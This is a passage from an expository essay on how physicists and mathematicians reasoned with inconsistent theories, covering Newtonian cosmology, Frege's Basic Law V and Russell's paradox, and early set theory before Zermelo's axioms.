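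The contradiction also depends on what one infers when the sum has no value. Someone who concludes only that the calculation has failed has not contradicted anything and can look for the force by another method. The contradiction arises only if one concludes that no force equals the sum, and therefore that there is no force to find by any method.

### Poisson's equation

A cleaner clash comes from an equation that Siméon Denis Poisson introduced in 1813, which avoids adding up infinitely many pulls. It uses the gravitational potential φ, a number for each point in space. Gravity pulls in the direction in which φ falls most steeply, and the steeper the fall, the stronger the pull. Poisson's equation is

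∇²φ = 4πGρ.

The left side is the sum of the second derivatives of φ in the three directions of space. φ cannot be the same everywhere, even though matter is spread evenly. If it were, its derivatives would be zero and so would the left side, while the right side is positive because ρ is positive.

Vickers doubts that physicists were committed to a constant potential, since they regarded φ as an aid to calculation, not a physical thing. However, the clash remains if we assume only that the *force* is the same everywhere. Then φ changes at a steady rate in one direction, its second derivatives are still zero, and the equation still fails. This weaker assumption is hard to give up if matter is the only source of gravity and every large region has the same surroundings.

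The simplest solutions that do satisfy the equation have the form φ = (2/3)πGρd², where d is the distance from some central point. They give a force of (4/3)πGρd towards that point, which matches Norton's result. The equation does not determine where the centre is. Vickers points out that this alone is not a contradiction, because an unknown constant could still have a value, whereas Grandi's series cannot. The problem is that any choice of centre makes the force differ from place to place.

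Vickers finds four contradictions in all. Each combines evenly spread matter with other assumptions that physicists took seriously at some time between 1700 and 1900:

- By Poisson's equation, the average force differs between widely separated regions. But if all matter and only matter causes gravity, it cannot differ.
- By the inverse-square law, the force is a sum with no value. But the laws of motion require a definite force.
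- Adding up potentials instead of forces gives infinity at every point, because a piece of matter's contribution falls off only as 1/r and each shell adds more than the one before. An infinite potential has no slope, so again there is no definite force where the laws of motion require one.
- By the inverse-square law there is no definite force, but by Poisson's equation there is.

### Why nobody noticed for two hundred years

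Part of Vickers's explanation is that nobody asked the right question. The contradictions concern the average force over a region so large that the matter in it counts as evenly spread, and it is not obvious why anyone would have wanted to know that. The actual force on a particular star depends on what is near it. Nineteenth-century experts on planetary motion mostly avoided questions about the universe as a whole. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who introduced the potential in the 1770s, never offered even a conjecture about the universe's structure. Three of the four contradictions need the potential, so they became derivable just as interest in cosmology was fading. Vickers even says that Newtonian cosmology did not exist in the nineteenth century in any meaningful sense.

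The remaining contradiction, between the inverse-square law and a definite force, could have been found in Newton's time. Vickers explains that it was missed because mathematicians misunderstood series like Grandi's, 1 − 1 + 1 − …. Many of them thought its value was ½. If the sum is S, then 1 − S is 1 − (1 − 1 + 1 − …), which is the original series again, so 1 − S = S and S = ½. Leibniz favoured this value, and Poisson held on to it all his life, even after Cauchy wrote in 1821 that a divergent series has no sum. People who believe that such sums have values will take a failed calculation as a reason to try another method.

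In an unpublished essay of 1684, Newton overlooked the fact that a divergent alternating series has no sum. Vickers thinks Newton tried to add up the gravitational forces in an infinite universe, got no answer and fell back on symmetry. Norton has suggested instead that Newton was so sure of the symmetry argument that he never did the calculation. Both are conjectures, but the same mistake is easier to document in later writers. In 1909 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who knew of Seeliger's result, wrote that it proved only that "one cannot carry out the calculation by this method", and he took the force to be zero. The astronomer David Layzer argued for zero as late as 1954. William McCrea corrected him the following year, pointing out that a force must exist to have any value, even zero.

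### Ignoring the contradiction or repairing it

According to Norton, McCrea seems not to have known of the contradiction in 1934, when he and Edward Milne studied a universe in which evenly spread matter expands or contracts. They calculated the force by dividing the matter into a ball and surrounding shells, and found that the matter moves exactly as it does in certain models based on Einstein's general relativity. Others, including Otto Heckmann and Engelbert Schücking in 1955, knew of the contradiction but ignored the unwanted forces. Seeliger and Einstein found the contradiction intolerable and tried to repair the theory.

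The repairs change either the distribution of matter or the law of gravitation at large distances, as *The cosmological constant problem* (2025) notes. Seeliger changed the law. He multiplied the inverse-square force by a factor that shrinks exponentially with distance, so that remote matter contributes almost nothing and the sum has a value. But Newton's law works so well within the solar system that the factor has to be nearly undetectable there, and Seeliger had great difficulty in measuring it. In 1917 Einstein considered changing Poisson's equation to

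∇²φ − λφ = 4πGρ,

where λ is a small constant. A potential of −4πGρ/λ everywhere now satisfies the equation, and because it has no slope, the force is zero everywhere. Einstein used this change to prepare readers for a similar one in general relativity, the cosmological constant.

Layzer kept Newton's law and gave up the infinite universe, allowing only huge but finite amounts of matter. This works because a finite sum has the same value in any order, so the choice of sphere makes no difference. *Discrete Newtonian Cosmology* (2013) likewise states that one can build a viable Newtonian cosmology for finitely many particles. Newton's gravitation applied to finitely many separate masses is therefore a good candidate for a consistent fragment, and it covers the calculations the theory was famous for. Astronomers predicting a planet's orbit added up the pulls of the sun and the other planets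 and did not mention the rest of the universe.

But if the universe is infinite, ignoring distant matter needs a justification. Saunders (2013), in *Rethinking Newton's Principia*, asks how astronomers could have learned anything about the planets from an inconsistent theory. He answers that Newton's methods depend only on how bodies move relative to one another. In a corollary to his laws, Newton had shown that adding the same acceleration to every body in a group does not change their relative motions. So an unknown force from distant matter does not change how the sun and the planets move relative to one another if it accelerates them all equally and in the same direction.

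### What the conflicting forces agree on

The forces from Norton's spheres give each body an acceleration proportional to its distance from the chosen centre, so moving the centre changes every acceleration by the same amount. Let k stand for (4/3)πGρ, and put two galaxies on a line at positions 3 and 5. With the centre at 0, their accelerations are −3k and −5k. With the centre at 10, they are +7k and +5k. Either way, the second galaxy accelerates towards the first at 2k. Wallace (2016), in *More problems for Newtonian cosmology*, notes that at most this relative acceleration is observable. Milne and McCrea could therefore choose any centre without affecting their predictions about how matter moves together or apart.

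Malament builds on this to escape the contradiction. He adopts a geometrical version of Newton's theory, in which gravity is a curvature of spacetime, much as in general relativity. Physicists ordinarily divide a falling body's motion into the straight path it would follow without gravity and the deflection that gravity causes. In Malament's version that division is a convention, and different centres merely correspond to different ways of making it. Norton accepts this solution but insists that it changes Newton's theory, because it gives up the idea that a body has one true acceleration. Norton seems right, since Newton and his successors before 1900 believed in the definite forces that the revised theory abolishes.

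The revised theory has its own difficulty. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton calculates the force by dividing the universe into infinite flat plates instead of a ball and shells. An infinite plate pulls equally hard at any distance. If the test mass is at a distance x from a chosen central plane, the plates more than x from the plane on one side cancel those on the other. The plates in between pull the mass towards the plane with a force per unit mass of 4πGρx, three times the force from a ball of radius x, and no force acts parallel to the plates. Evenly spread matter would then collapse in one direction only, whereas with balls it collapses equally in all three. Both results satisfy Poisson's equation. Changing the shape of the pieces therefore changes the relative accelerations, which moving the centre does not.

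Wallace generalises the point. For an isolated group of bodies, physicists require the potential to approach zero far away, which leaves only one solution. In an evenly filled universe, no solution meets that condition. Without it, one can add a term such as

Λ(t)(2z² − x² − y²)

to the potential, where Λ may vary with time in any smooth way. The second derivatives of this term add up to zero, so Poisson's equation still holds, but the term stretches or squeezes any cloud of matter. Saunders's version, which uses only relative accelerations, excludes such terms, but Wallace finds that it conflicts with general relativity for universes that expand at different rates in different directions. He concludes that Newtonian gravitation has no fully satisfactory cosmological form.

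These difficulties hardly affect the planets. If the universe contained six hydrogen atoms per cubic metre, a generous estimate of its average density, even the plates would change the earth's acceleration relative to the sun by only about 10⁻²⁴ metres per second squared. The sun's pull on the earth is more than 10²¹ times as large. Astronomers could use either method, or leave out the distant matter, without any measurable effect on an orbit.

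### Choosing a conclusion by its content

The physicists who used the theory for the universe as a whole had no such protection. They had to accept one force and ignore the others. Norton could not find any who did this by changing their rules of inference, as defenders of paraconsistent logics might suggest. They seem to have relied on what they knew about the physical situation, an approach he calls content-driven control.

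In the static universe that Seeliger and Einstein considered, symmetry justified choosing zero force, since any other force would have to point in some direction and nothing about the matter makes one direction special. The expanding universe of Milne and McCrea needed a different argument, because the accepted force there is (4/3)πGρR. Norton gives two reasons for accepting it. A finite ball of matter has this force without contradiction, and the force stays the same as the ball grows without limit. The resulting motion also agrees with general relativity, which would not be true for any other choice of force.

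Norton admits that this looks ad hoc, since every rejected force follows from the assumptions just as validly as the accepted one. He justifies it by arguing that a successful but inconsistent theory is probably close to a consistent theory that would be about as successful. Physicists can argue about what that corrected theory would imply even if they don't know what it is. For example, if any reasonable correction would respect the symmetry of the universe, it would give zero force in the static case, so physicists accept zero as a prediction of the unknown theory. Zero also follows from the inconsistent theory, but this is no evidence for it, because every other value follows too. This reasoning uses ordinary logic, and explosion does not threaten it because it is about the contradictory assumptions and does not use them as premises.

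The proposal explains how physicists could choose sensibly, but its success depends on guessing the correction well. The symmetry argument gave zero force, so evenly spread matter could stay where it is. In general relativity, as *Cosmological Dynamics* notes, such matter cannot remain static without an addition such as the cosmological constant. The ball and shells therefore gave the better answer, judged by the theory that replaced Newton's, and the symmetry argument misled Newton, Arrhenius and Layzer. Norton himself later called the idea that physical intuition can override well-established equations "risky". Milne and McCrea's choice is easier to defend, but partly because general relativity already existed in 1934 and they could compare their results with it, which Seeliger could not do.

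Physicists studying the radiation inside a hot cavity in the early twentieth century faced an open contradiction. Classical electrodynamics allowed the energies of the oscillators in the cavity to vary continuously, but Max Planck's formula for the radiation, which fitted the measurements, required energies in whole multiples of a fixed amount. The physicists combined some results from the classical theory with a quantum calculation of the average energy. *The Logical Inconsistency of the Old Quantum Theory of Black Body Radiation* (Norton 1987) describes how they chose the classical results carefully but never stated a rule for choosing them. Norton found that their choices fit the rule that a classical result may be used only if it holds whatever the size of the energy steps, including zero. This rule allows the formula relating an oscillator's average energy to the surrounding radiation,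 but excludes the claim that energies are continuous. Norton then replaced classical electrodynamics with a short list of properties of radiation that do not include continuity, and showed that Planck's formula still follows. He conjectured, but did not prove, that this smaller theory is consistent. If it is, the physicists had been working within a consistent fragment without identifying it.

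## Frege's system of arithmetic

The German mathematician Gottlob Frege wrote down every axiom and rule of inference he used, so one can check whether his reasoning stayed inside a consistent fragment of his system. He set out the system in *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* ("Basic Laws of Arithmetic"), published in two volumes in 1893 and 1903, and a contradiction follows from it in a few lines. Logicians still accept its proofs of the laws of arithmetic, because those proofs barely need the axiom that causes the contradiction.

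Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is a branch of logic. Kant had held that mathematics needs a faculty of intuition as well as general principles of reasoning, as when someone pictures a triangle to prove a theorem about it. Frege agreed about geometry but not about arithmetic. In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884) he sketched proofs of the basic laws of number, but admitted that he might have unknowingly used a premise from outside logic. He wrote the *Grundgesetze* to remove this doubt, giving every step of each proof in a formal language he had designed for the purpose. In a letter of 1882 he said that this language "will not let through anything that was not expressly presupposed".

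The method exposed one mistake. According to Heck's *The Basic Laws of Cardinal Number* (2019), Frege's 1884 sketch of the proof that every number has a successor relies on a statement he later thought unprovable, and the *Grundgesetze* has a corrected proof. But the method could not reveal a contradiction in the axioms themselves.

### Basic Law V

Frege distinguished objects from concepts. The number 6 is an object, and it falls under the concept "even number". Each concept has an extension, which is itself an object and is something like the set of things that fall under the concept. Write Fx for "x falls under F" and εF for the extension of F. Basic Law V is then

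εF = εG ↔ ∀x(Fx ↔ Gx).

Under Law V, two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same objects fall under both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Theorem and Foundations for Arithmetic* (1998) gives the example of "that which added to 4 equals 5" and "that which added to 2² equals 5". Only the number 1 falls under either concept, so they have the same extension. Frege took Law V to be a law of pure logic, though he wrote in the preface to the first volume that if anyone disputed one of his axioms, it would be this one.

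The system also contains comprehension for concepts. For any condition A(x) that the language can express, there is a concept under which exactly the objects that meet the condition fall:

∃G∀x(Gx ↔ A(x)).

Frege did not list this as an axiom, but his rule for substituting formulas for concept letters has the same effect. The condition may contain phrases such as "some concept" or "every concept".

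### Russell's paradox

The extension of "horse" is not a horse, so it does not fall under its own concept, whereas the extension of "is an extension" does. The extension of "horse" therefore meets the condition that x is the extension of some concept under which x does not fall, or in symbols ∃F(x = εF and not Fx). The contradiction comes from asking whether the extension of this condition itself meets the condition.

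1. There is a concept R under which exactly the objects that meet the condition fall. (This step uses comprehension.)
2. R has an extension. Call it r, so that r = εR.
3. Suppose that r falls under R. Then r meets the condition, so r is the extension of some concept F under which r does not fall.
4. F and R now have the same extension. By Law V the same objects fall under both, and since r does not fall under F, it does not fall under R either. This contradicts the supposition, so r does not fall under R.
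5. But r is the extension of R. It is therefore the extension of some concept under which it does not fall, namely R, so it meets the condition. (This step uses comprehension again, because R has to be one of the concepts that "some concept" covers.)
6. Hence r falls under R, which contradicts line 4.

The argument uses only one direction of Law V, namely that if two concepts have the same extension, the same objects fall under both. Frege saw nothing wrong with the other direction.

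Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction in June 1902, when the second volume was about to go to press. Frege quickly added an appendix with two derivations of the contradiction. One is given above, and the other uses the extension of everything that does not belong to itself, as in the paradox for sets.

The contradiction had gone unnoticed since 1893, and Frege believed he had ruled out any contradiction. In the first volume he argued that every expression of his language stands for something, which would have made the system consistent. Wright (2019), in *How did the serpent of inconsistency enter Frege's paradise?*, explains the philosopher Michael Dummett's objection that this argument is circular. To show that a sentence beginning "for every concept" has a truth value, Frege relied on the simpler sentences from which he had built it, but those sentences may themselves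 contain "for every concept".

### From Hume's Principle to infinitely many numbers

For his arithmetic, Frege needed Law V only as a means to another principle, which philosophers now call Hume's Principle because Frege quoted David Hume in support of it. Write #F for the number of Fs. The principle is

#F = #G ↔ F ≈ G,

where F ≈ G means that some relation pairs off the Fs and the Gs one to one. If every cup on a table stands on its own saucer and no saucer is empty, there are as many cups as saucers, and one can know this without counting either.

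Frege defined 0 as the number of things that are not identical with themselves. There are no such things, so 0 exists even if nothing else does. Since 0 can itself be counted, 1 is the number of things identical with 0, 2 is the number of things identical with 0 or 1, and so on. By Hume's Principle, 0 and 1 are different, because zero objects cannot be paired off with one object.

To prove that every number has a successor, Frege needed general definitions of "next" and "natural number", because a list of definitions of individual numbers would not be enough. He defined m as preceding n if there is a concept F, and an object w falling under it, such that n is the number of Fs and m is the number of Fs other than w. For example, *Principia Mathematica* has two authors, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead. Leaving out Russell leaves one, so 1 precedes 2.

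Two facts about this relation follow from Hume's Principle. Nothing precedes 0, because a concept whose number is 0 has no object to leave out. No two numbers precede the same number, because if the Fs pair off with the Gs and we remove one object from each, the remaining Fs and Gs still pair off.

The definition of "natural number" refers to all concepts. In a slightly simplified form, n is a natural number if it falls under every concept F that meets two conditions: 0 falls under F, and whenever an object falls under F, so does whatever that object precedes. Mathematical induction follows almost directly. If 0 has a property, and the property always passes from one natural number to the next, then every natural number has it.

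Frege used induction to prove that every natural number n precedes the number of numbers from 0 to n. When n is 0, the range contains only 0, and removing it leaves nothing, so 0 precedes the number of numbers in the range. Suppose the claim is true of d, and that d precedes a. A number precedes at most one thing, so a must be the number of numbers from 0 to d. But the numbers from 0 to d are the numbers from 0 to a with a left out, so a precedes the number of numbers from 0 to a.

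The last part of the argument requires that a is not already among the numbers from 0 to d. Frege had already proved this by showing that no natural number comes after itself in the series. Every natural number therefore has a successor that does not occur earlier in the series, so there are infinitely many natural numbers. Together these results give the Dedekind–Peano axioms, from which the rest of arithmetic follows. Philosophers call the derivation of these axioms from Hume's Principle "Frege's theorem", a name suggested by the logician George Boolos.

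### What Frege used Law V for

Frege derived Hume's Principle from Law V and a definition of number, rather than taking it as an axiom. He defined the number of Fs as an extension that collects the extensions of all concepts whose instances can be matched one-to-one with the Fs, so the number 2 is in effect the collection of all pairs.

Since an inconsistent system proves everything, logicians had little reason to study the proofs Frege gave in his. Peter Geach noticed in 1955 that Frege's informal proofs of 1884 make very limited use of extensions, and in 1983 Crispin Wright worked out in detail how to derive arithmetic from Hume's Principle alone. It was harder to tell whether the formal proofs of the *Grundgesetze* also avoided Law V, a question Heck recalls Boolos asking in the summer of 1991. Names for extensions appear on almost every page of these proofs, and almost every result depends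 on Frege's Theorem 1, which says that an object belongs to the extension of a concept F exactly when it falls under F. Russell's paradox follows directly from this theorem if F is "does not belong to itself".

But Frege used the theorem mostly for convenience, writing the equivalent of "every extension to which a belongs" where he could have written "every concept F under which a falls". Heck (1993), in *The development of arithmetic in Frege's Grundgesetze der arithmetik*, showed that Frege's derivation of the axioms of arithmetic from Hume's Principle does not depend on Law V. The only use of extensions that is hard to remove is in Frege's definition of ordered pairs. He needed pairs to prove a later theorem, that any two series satisfying his axioms have the same structure, not to derive the axioms.

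Hume's Principle is consistent if second-order arithmetic, the usual theory of the natural numbers and sets of them, is consistent. John Burgess and Boolos found a simple proof in the 1980s, and Roberts and Shapiro repeat it in *Hume's Principle, Bad Company, and the axiom of choice*. Let the natural numbers be the only objects. If a set D of them has n members, let #D be n + 1, and if D is infinite, let #D be 0. Any two infinite sets of natural numbers can be paired off one to one, so two sets get the same number exactly when they can be paired off, as Hume's Principle requires. A contradiction derived from Hume's Principle would therefore translate into a contradiction in second-order arithmetic, and nobody has found one there.

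So Frege's results rested on a fragment that is consistent if second-order arithmetic is, although he had not isolated it as his system. He probably did not stay inside it by accident. Heck gives two pieces of evidence that Frege knew his proofs needed only Hume's Principle. One is a 1902 letter, quoted in Heck's *Frege's Principle* (1995), in which Frege discusses with Russell whether a principle of this kind could replace Law V. The other is that Frege did not give a much shorter proof from Law V that every number has a successor, though he could easily have found it.

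Heck attributes this restraint to the arbitrariness of Frege's definition. The number 6 could be the extension of "concept under which six objects fall", or equally the extension of "concept under which only the numbers 0 to 5 fall". Frege wanted to prove truths about numbers as people ordinarily understand them, so nothing in his proofs could depend on this choice. Once he had Hume's Principle, he had to set his definition aside, and after that he had little need for Law V. If Heck is right, Frege avoided the contradiction because of a standard he had adopted for an unrelated reason.

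### Keeping Law V and restricting comprehension

The derivation of Russell's paradox uses both Law V and comprehension. One way to remove the contradiction is to replace Law V with Hume's Principle. Another is to keep Law V and restrict comprehension so that it allows fewer concepts.

Terence Parsons showed in 1987 that Law V is consistent in first-order logic, which has no phrases such as "every concept". According to *Fregean abstraction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory* (Hamkins 2023), Parsons starts with an infinite stock of objects and assigns them as extensions in stages. He first assigns extensions to conditions that do not mention extensions, and at each later stage to conditions that mention only extensions already assigned.

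Heck (1996), in *The Consistency of Predicative Fragments of Frege's Grundgesetze der Arithmetik*, extended this result to a system that also quantifies over concepts. In Heck's system, comprehension applies only to predicative conditions, which are those that do not contain "some concept" or "every concept". Russell's paradox uses the condition "x is the extension of some concept under which x does not fall", which is not predicative because it contains "some concept".

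The derivation now fails at line 5. One can still write down the condition, it still has an extension r, and Law V still applies to r. Lines 3 and 4 still prove that r does not meet the condition. But line 5 uses R as an example of a concept whose extension is r and under which r does not fall, and without comprehension R need not exist. The system in fact proves that there is no such concept, and no contradiction follows.

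Heck proves consistency much as Parsons does, and the proof shows why unrestricted comprehension is harder to handle. Finding out which objects meet a condition containing "some concept" requires already knowing which concepts there are. But if such conditions also determine concepts, knowing which concepts there are requires first knowing which objects meet the conditions.

The arithmetic that survives is weak. Heck derives the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which covers successor, addition and multiplication but has no induction, and shows that somewhat stronger theories can be interpreted inside it. Albert Visser later determined the system's exact strength, which is far below that of primitive recursive arithmetic, itself a modest theory. Other logicians have looked for where the contradiction returns. In 2002 Fernando Ferreira and Kai Wehmeier proved, contrary to a conjecture of Heck's,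 that the system stays consistent if it also allows conditions that can be written both as "some concept is such that …" and as "every concept is such that …", with no further mention of concepts in general. Comprehension for all conditions of the first form, which include Russell's, contradicts Law V.

These results also help to explain Frege's one essential use of Law V, which was to derive Hume's Principle. The derivation uses both directions of the law, including the dangerous one, but Heck finds that it needs only predicative comprehension, so it can be done entirely within the consistent system. Frege's proof that every natural number has a successor does need the stronger form of comprehension, because its induction involves the definition of "natural number", which quantifies over all concepts. But by then he had Hume's Principle and no longer needed Law V.

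Frege's reasoning can therefore be divided as Brown and Priest divided the calculus. One chunk contains Law V and predicative comprehension, the other contains unrestricted comprehension, and only Hume's Principle passes from the first to the second. This leaves a gap in the justification, because the proof in the first chunk establishes Hume's Principle only for the concepts that exist there, and the second chunk applies it to many more. The model of Burgess and Boolos shows that this wider use is safe, but Frege had no such proof.

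### Whether to blame comprehension or Law V

In *Frege: Philosophy of Mathematics* (1991), Dummett blamed comprehension for the contradiction, attributing it to the quantifiers over concepts in Frege's language, and accused Frege of "amazing insouciance" in explaining them. The predicative system supports his view because it keeps every instance of Law V and is still consistent. The circularity that arises when one tries to specify which concepts there are also supports it.

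Boolos defended the usual view that Law V is the source of the contradiction, because it requires at least as many objects as concepts. A concept can apply to three objects in eight ways, from none of them to all of them. Georg Cantor proved that there are always more such ways than objects, even when there are infinitely many objects. Comprehension is consistent on its own, since all its instances are true in a universe with a single object and two concepts, one that applies to the object and one that does not.

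The counting argument shows that Law V cannot be true if there is a concept for every collection of objects. Heck points out that this does not explain why one can *derive* a contradiction, since a theory in second-order logic can be impossible to satisfy in this way even if it proves no contradiction. Wright adds that Russell's derivation still works if the quantifiers over concepts range only over expressions of the language. There are no more expressions than natural numbers, so the contradiction is not due to a shortage of objects.

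Dummett's position also has a weakness, because mathematicians use unrestricted comprehension throughout classical mathematics without trouble, and it is compatible with Hume's Principle. Heck held in 1996 that one could plausibly blame unrestricted comprehension only if a reasonably strong theory remained without it. Visser's result counts against Dummett by this standard.

Dummett also gave a different diagnosis, that Frege had no inkling of "indefinitely extensible" concepts. These are concepts for which any definite collection of instances leads to a further instance outside it. For example, any definite collection of classes that are not members of themselves is itself a class that is not a member of itself, and it is not in the collection. Boolos replied that Frege's lack of any such suspicion was to his credit. Wright thinks Dummett's diagnosis is correct for Law V only if we assume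 that the full logic of concepts, with unrestricted comprehension, really is logic.

Hamkins argues against comprehension on new grounds, by proving a version of Law V within ZF, the standard axioms for sets without the axiom of choice. His concepts are definable classes. Each consists of all the sets that meet some condition in the language of set theory, where the condition may refer to particular sets as parameters. Because one class can have many definitions, Hamkins puts all the formulas in a fixed order and takes the first one that defines the class with some parameter. The class's extension is the pair consisting of this formula, coded as a set, and the set of parameters with which it defines the class, taken from the lowest possible level of the set hierarchy. Two definable classes get the same pair exactly when they have the same members, so Law V holds.

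Russell's paradox does not arise, because the language of set theory cannot express the relation "x falls under the concept whose extension is y". Hamkins shows that it cannot do so for essentially the same reason that, by Tarski's theorem, it cannot define truth for its own sentences. Frege could express the relation by writing "some concept F has the extension y, and x falls under F", and Hamkins considers this the real mistake in his system. The result shows that Law V is not contradictory by itself, but it would not have helped Frege much. One can translate every statement about these extensions into one that does not mention them, so Law V proves nothing about sets that ZF could not already prove, and any arithmetic comes from the axioms of ZF.

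It seems to me that neither principle is at fault in isolation, and that the choice depends on what one wants to keep. Replacing Law V with Hume's Principle preserves all the arithmetic Frege proved, while restricting comprehension loses most of it. For explaining why his results were reliable, the first repair is therefore the more useful. (A third option keeps both principles and changes the logic, as Schloeder, in *Basic Rules of Arithmetic*, does.)

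### What Frege lost

In the appendix, Frege tried to repair his system by weakening Law V. Two concepts would have the same extension if the same objects, other than the extensions themselves, fell under both. This blocks Russell's argument, which depends on whether an extension falls under its own concept. But W. V. Quine later showed that the new law implies that at most one object exists. Arithmetic is then impossible, since 0 and 1 would be the same. Frege's logic already required two objects, because he treated truth and falsity as objects.

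The inconsistency did little damage outside Frege's own project, because no calculation depended on the *Grundgesetze*. Frege did lose his claim that arithmetic is pure logic. In his reply to Russell, which Hamkins quotes, he wrote that "the sole possible foundations of arithmetic" seemed to vanish along with Law V.

Frege could have fallen back on Hume's Principle, which he had considered, but he had raised a difficulty with it in 1884. The principle settles whether the number of cups is the same as the number of saucers, but not whether the number of cups is Julius Caesar. Frege held that numbers are objects and wanted his account to determine which objects they are, so he identified them with extensions. He also told Russell that he had found no way to explain how we grasp logical objects except as extensions of concepts.

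Frege declined to treat Hume's Principle as a definition of number, but Wright and other philosophers have since proposed it as something close to one. Dummett and Boolos responded with what philosophers call the bad company objection. They pointed out that Law V has the same form as Hume's Principle, since each introduces objects for concepts and states when two concepts have the same object. If that form was not enough to justify Law V, they argued, it cannot be enough to justify Hume's Principle.

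Consistency is not enough to separate the good principles from the bad. Wright himself described a "nuisance principle", which gives two concepts the same object exactly when only finitely many things fall under one but not the other. The principle can hold in a finite universe, where any two concepts meet this condition and a single object is enough, but in an infinite universe it requires more objects than there are. Hume's Principle requires infinitely many objects, so the two principles contradict each other although each is consistent. Weir (2003), in *Neo-Fregeanism*, calls the general problem an embarrassment of riches because many consistent principles conflict with one another.

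Wright (2001), in *On the Philosophical Significance of Frege's Theorem*, recommends accepting only conservative principles, which, roughly, imply nothing new about objects other than those they introduce. This excludes the nuisance principle, which limits how many objects of any kind there can be. A common later proposal is to accept a principle only if it is stable, meaning that it can be true in every sufficiently large universe. Hume's Principle passes this test if the axiom of choice is true. Roberts and Shapiro show that without this axiom, Hume's Principle can fail the test, given some mild further assumptions about large sets. A philosopher who relies on stability therefore needs substantial set theory to defend an axiom for arithmetic, which makes it hard to claim that arithmetic needs only logic and a definition.

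In *Bad company tamed* (2009), Linnebo takes an approach closer to Dummett's. He permits every principle of this form, including Law V, and avoids paradox by restricting which concepts there are. This again reduces the theory's mathematical strength. *Linnebo's Abstractionism and the Bad Company Problem* (2023) notes that the restricted axioms of his later theory are too weak for substantial parts of mathematics, and argues that his two methods of strengthening them do not fully solve the problem.

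None of this casts doubt on Frege's theorem as mathematics, but the consistency proof covers less than Frege wanted. In the model of Burgess and Boolos, the only things to count are natural numbers. Frege believed that arithmetic applies to everything, so he needed Hume's Principle to be safe to add to any legitimate theory, whether its objects are people, stars or points in space.

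## Set theory before its axioms

When Russell wrote to Frege in 1902, mathematicians had been reasoning about infinite sets for nearly thirty years. Few of them used Frege's formal system, but many treated sets as freely as he treated extensions. Unrestricted comprehension for sets is the principle that every condition determines a set. In symbols, for any condition A(x),

∃y∀x(x ∈ y ↔ A(x)),

where x ∈ y means that x is a member of y. The condition "x is not a member of itself" turns this principle into Russell's paradox. Yet most of the theorems from those thirty years are still in textbooks, because their proofs used very little of the principle.

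### What mathematicians proved between 1874 and 1908

Ernst Zermelo, who published the first widely used axioms for sets in 1908, credited Georg Cantor and Richard Dedekind with creating the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory*, set-theoretic mathematics was already on the rise in algebra, number theory and geometry as well as analysis before Cantor made his main contributions.

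In 1872 Dedekind wrote that a line is infinitely richer in points than the rational numbers (the fractions) are in numbers. Dauben, in *Georg Cantor and the Battle for Transfinite Set*, sees a serious weakness in this statement, since Dedekind could not have said how much richer. The rational numbers can be paired one to one with the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in November 1873 Cantor made the comparison precise by asking Dedekind whether all the real numbers can be too. Within weeks Cantor had proved that they cannot.

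In an 1874 paper, Cantor showed that any list of real numbers misses at least one number in every interval. He also showed how to list the algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. He sorted the equations by a measure of size, with only finitely many equations of each size, and each equation has finitely many solutions. Together, the two results show that every interval contains numbers that are not algebraic. Joseph Liouville had already proved this in the 1840s by constructing such numbers, so mathematicians could check Cantor's new method against a known result.

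Cantor then proved that a square has exactly as many points as one of its sides, and he extended the counting numbers past the finite ones. In 1888 Dedekind derived the laws of arithmetic from a definition of the natural numbers in terms of sets and mappings. Felix Bernstein proved in the 1890s that if each of two sets can be paired off with a part of the other, the sets have the same size. In 1904 Zermelo proved that every set can be put in an order in which each non-empty part has a first member. He used the axiom of choice, the principle that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way to pick one member from each.

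### The diagonal argument

Cantor's best-known proof, from 1891, shows that every set has more subsets than members. Take the set {a, b, c} and assign one of its subsets to each member, for instance

- {a, b} to a
- {c} to b
- the empty set to c.

Let D be the set of members that do not belong to their assigned subsets. Since a belongs to {a, b}, it is not in D. But b does not belong to {c}, and c does not belong to the empty set, so D = {b, c}. No member is assigned D, because D differs from a's subset on whether a belongs, from b's on whether b belongs, and from c's on whether c belongs.

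A set with three members has eight subsets, so here one could simply have counted. The argument is useful because it also works for infinite sets. Let S be any set, and let f assign a subset f(x) to each member x. Define

D = {x ∈ S : x ∉ f(x)}.

Suppose f assigns the subset D to some member d, so that D = f(d). Then d belongs to D exactly when d does not belong to f(d), which is D itself. This is impossible, so f assigns D to no member, and every such f leaves out at least one subset.

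Now suppose that there is a set V of all sets, and that sets contain only sets. Every member of V is then a subset of V, so f can assign each set to itself. With this choice, D is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. By Cantor's argument, D is not a value of f. But D is a set, so it belongs to V, and f assigns D to itself. D is therefore a member of itself exactly when it is not. Russell found his paradox in 1901 by working through Cantor's proof in this way.

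The construction is the same in both cases, but the contradiction has a different effect. In the proof about S, it refutes a supposition that Cantor made only in order to refute it, namely that D = f(d). With V there is no such supposition to give up. Unrestricted comprehension provides V (by the condition "x = x") and also D, and D belongs to V because everything does. The contradiction therefore follows from the theory itself. (Cantor's theorem does not depend on avoiding this contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Zach Weber proved it in a set theory that keeps unrestricted comprehension and changes the logic.)

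### Zermelo's separation axiom

Zermelo replaced unrestricted comprehension with an axiom that only selects members from a set already given. For any set y and any condition A(x), there is a set z such that

∀x(x ∈ z ↔ (x ∈ y and A(x))).

Under the separation axiom, for any set y and any condition, there is a set of exactly those x in y that meet the condition. *Consistency of Quine's New Foundations* (2014) describes the requirement that x come from y as a guard on the condition. Cantor proved that any set S has more subsets than members. The set D in his proof has such a guard, because it contains only members of S, so the proof works unchanged under the separation axiom.

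Russell's condition causes no contradiction when it can only select members from an existing set. For any set y, let R be the set of members of y that are not members of themselves. If R belonged to y, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not, so R does not belong to y. Every set therefore omits some set, and the same reasoning that made the old theory inconsistent proves in the new one that there is no set of all sets.

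Separation only selects members from an existing set, so Zermelo added axioms to supply such sets. They include one for the set of all subsets of a given set and one for the set of all members of its members. The earlier proofs mostly needed no more than this. Cantor's proof of 1874 selects from the real numbers, and Bernstein's proof cuts two given sets into parts and matches the parts. These mathematicians had apparently been working in a consistent fragment of set theory, though Zermelo admitted that he could not prove his axioms consistent.

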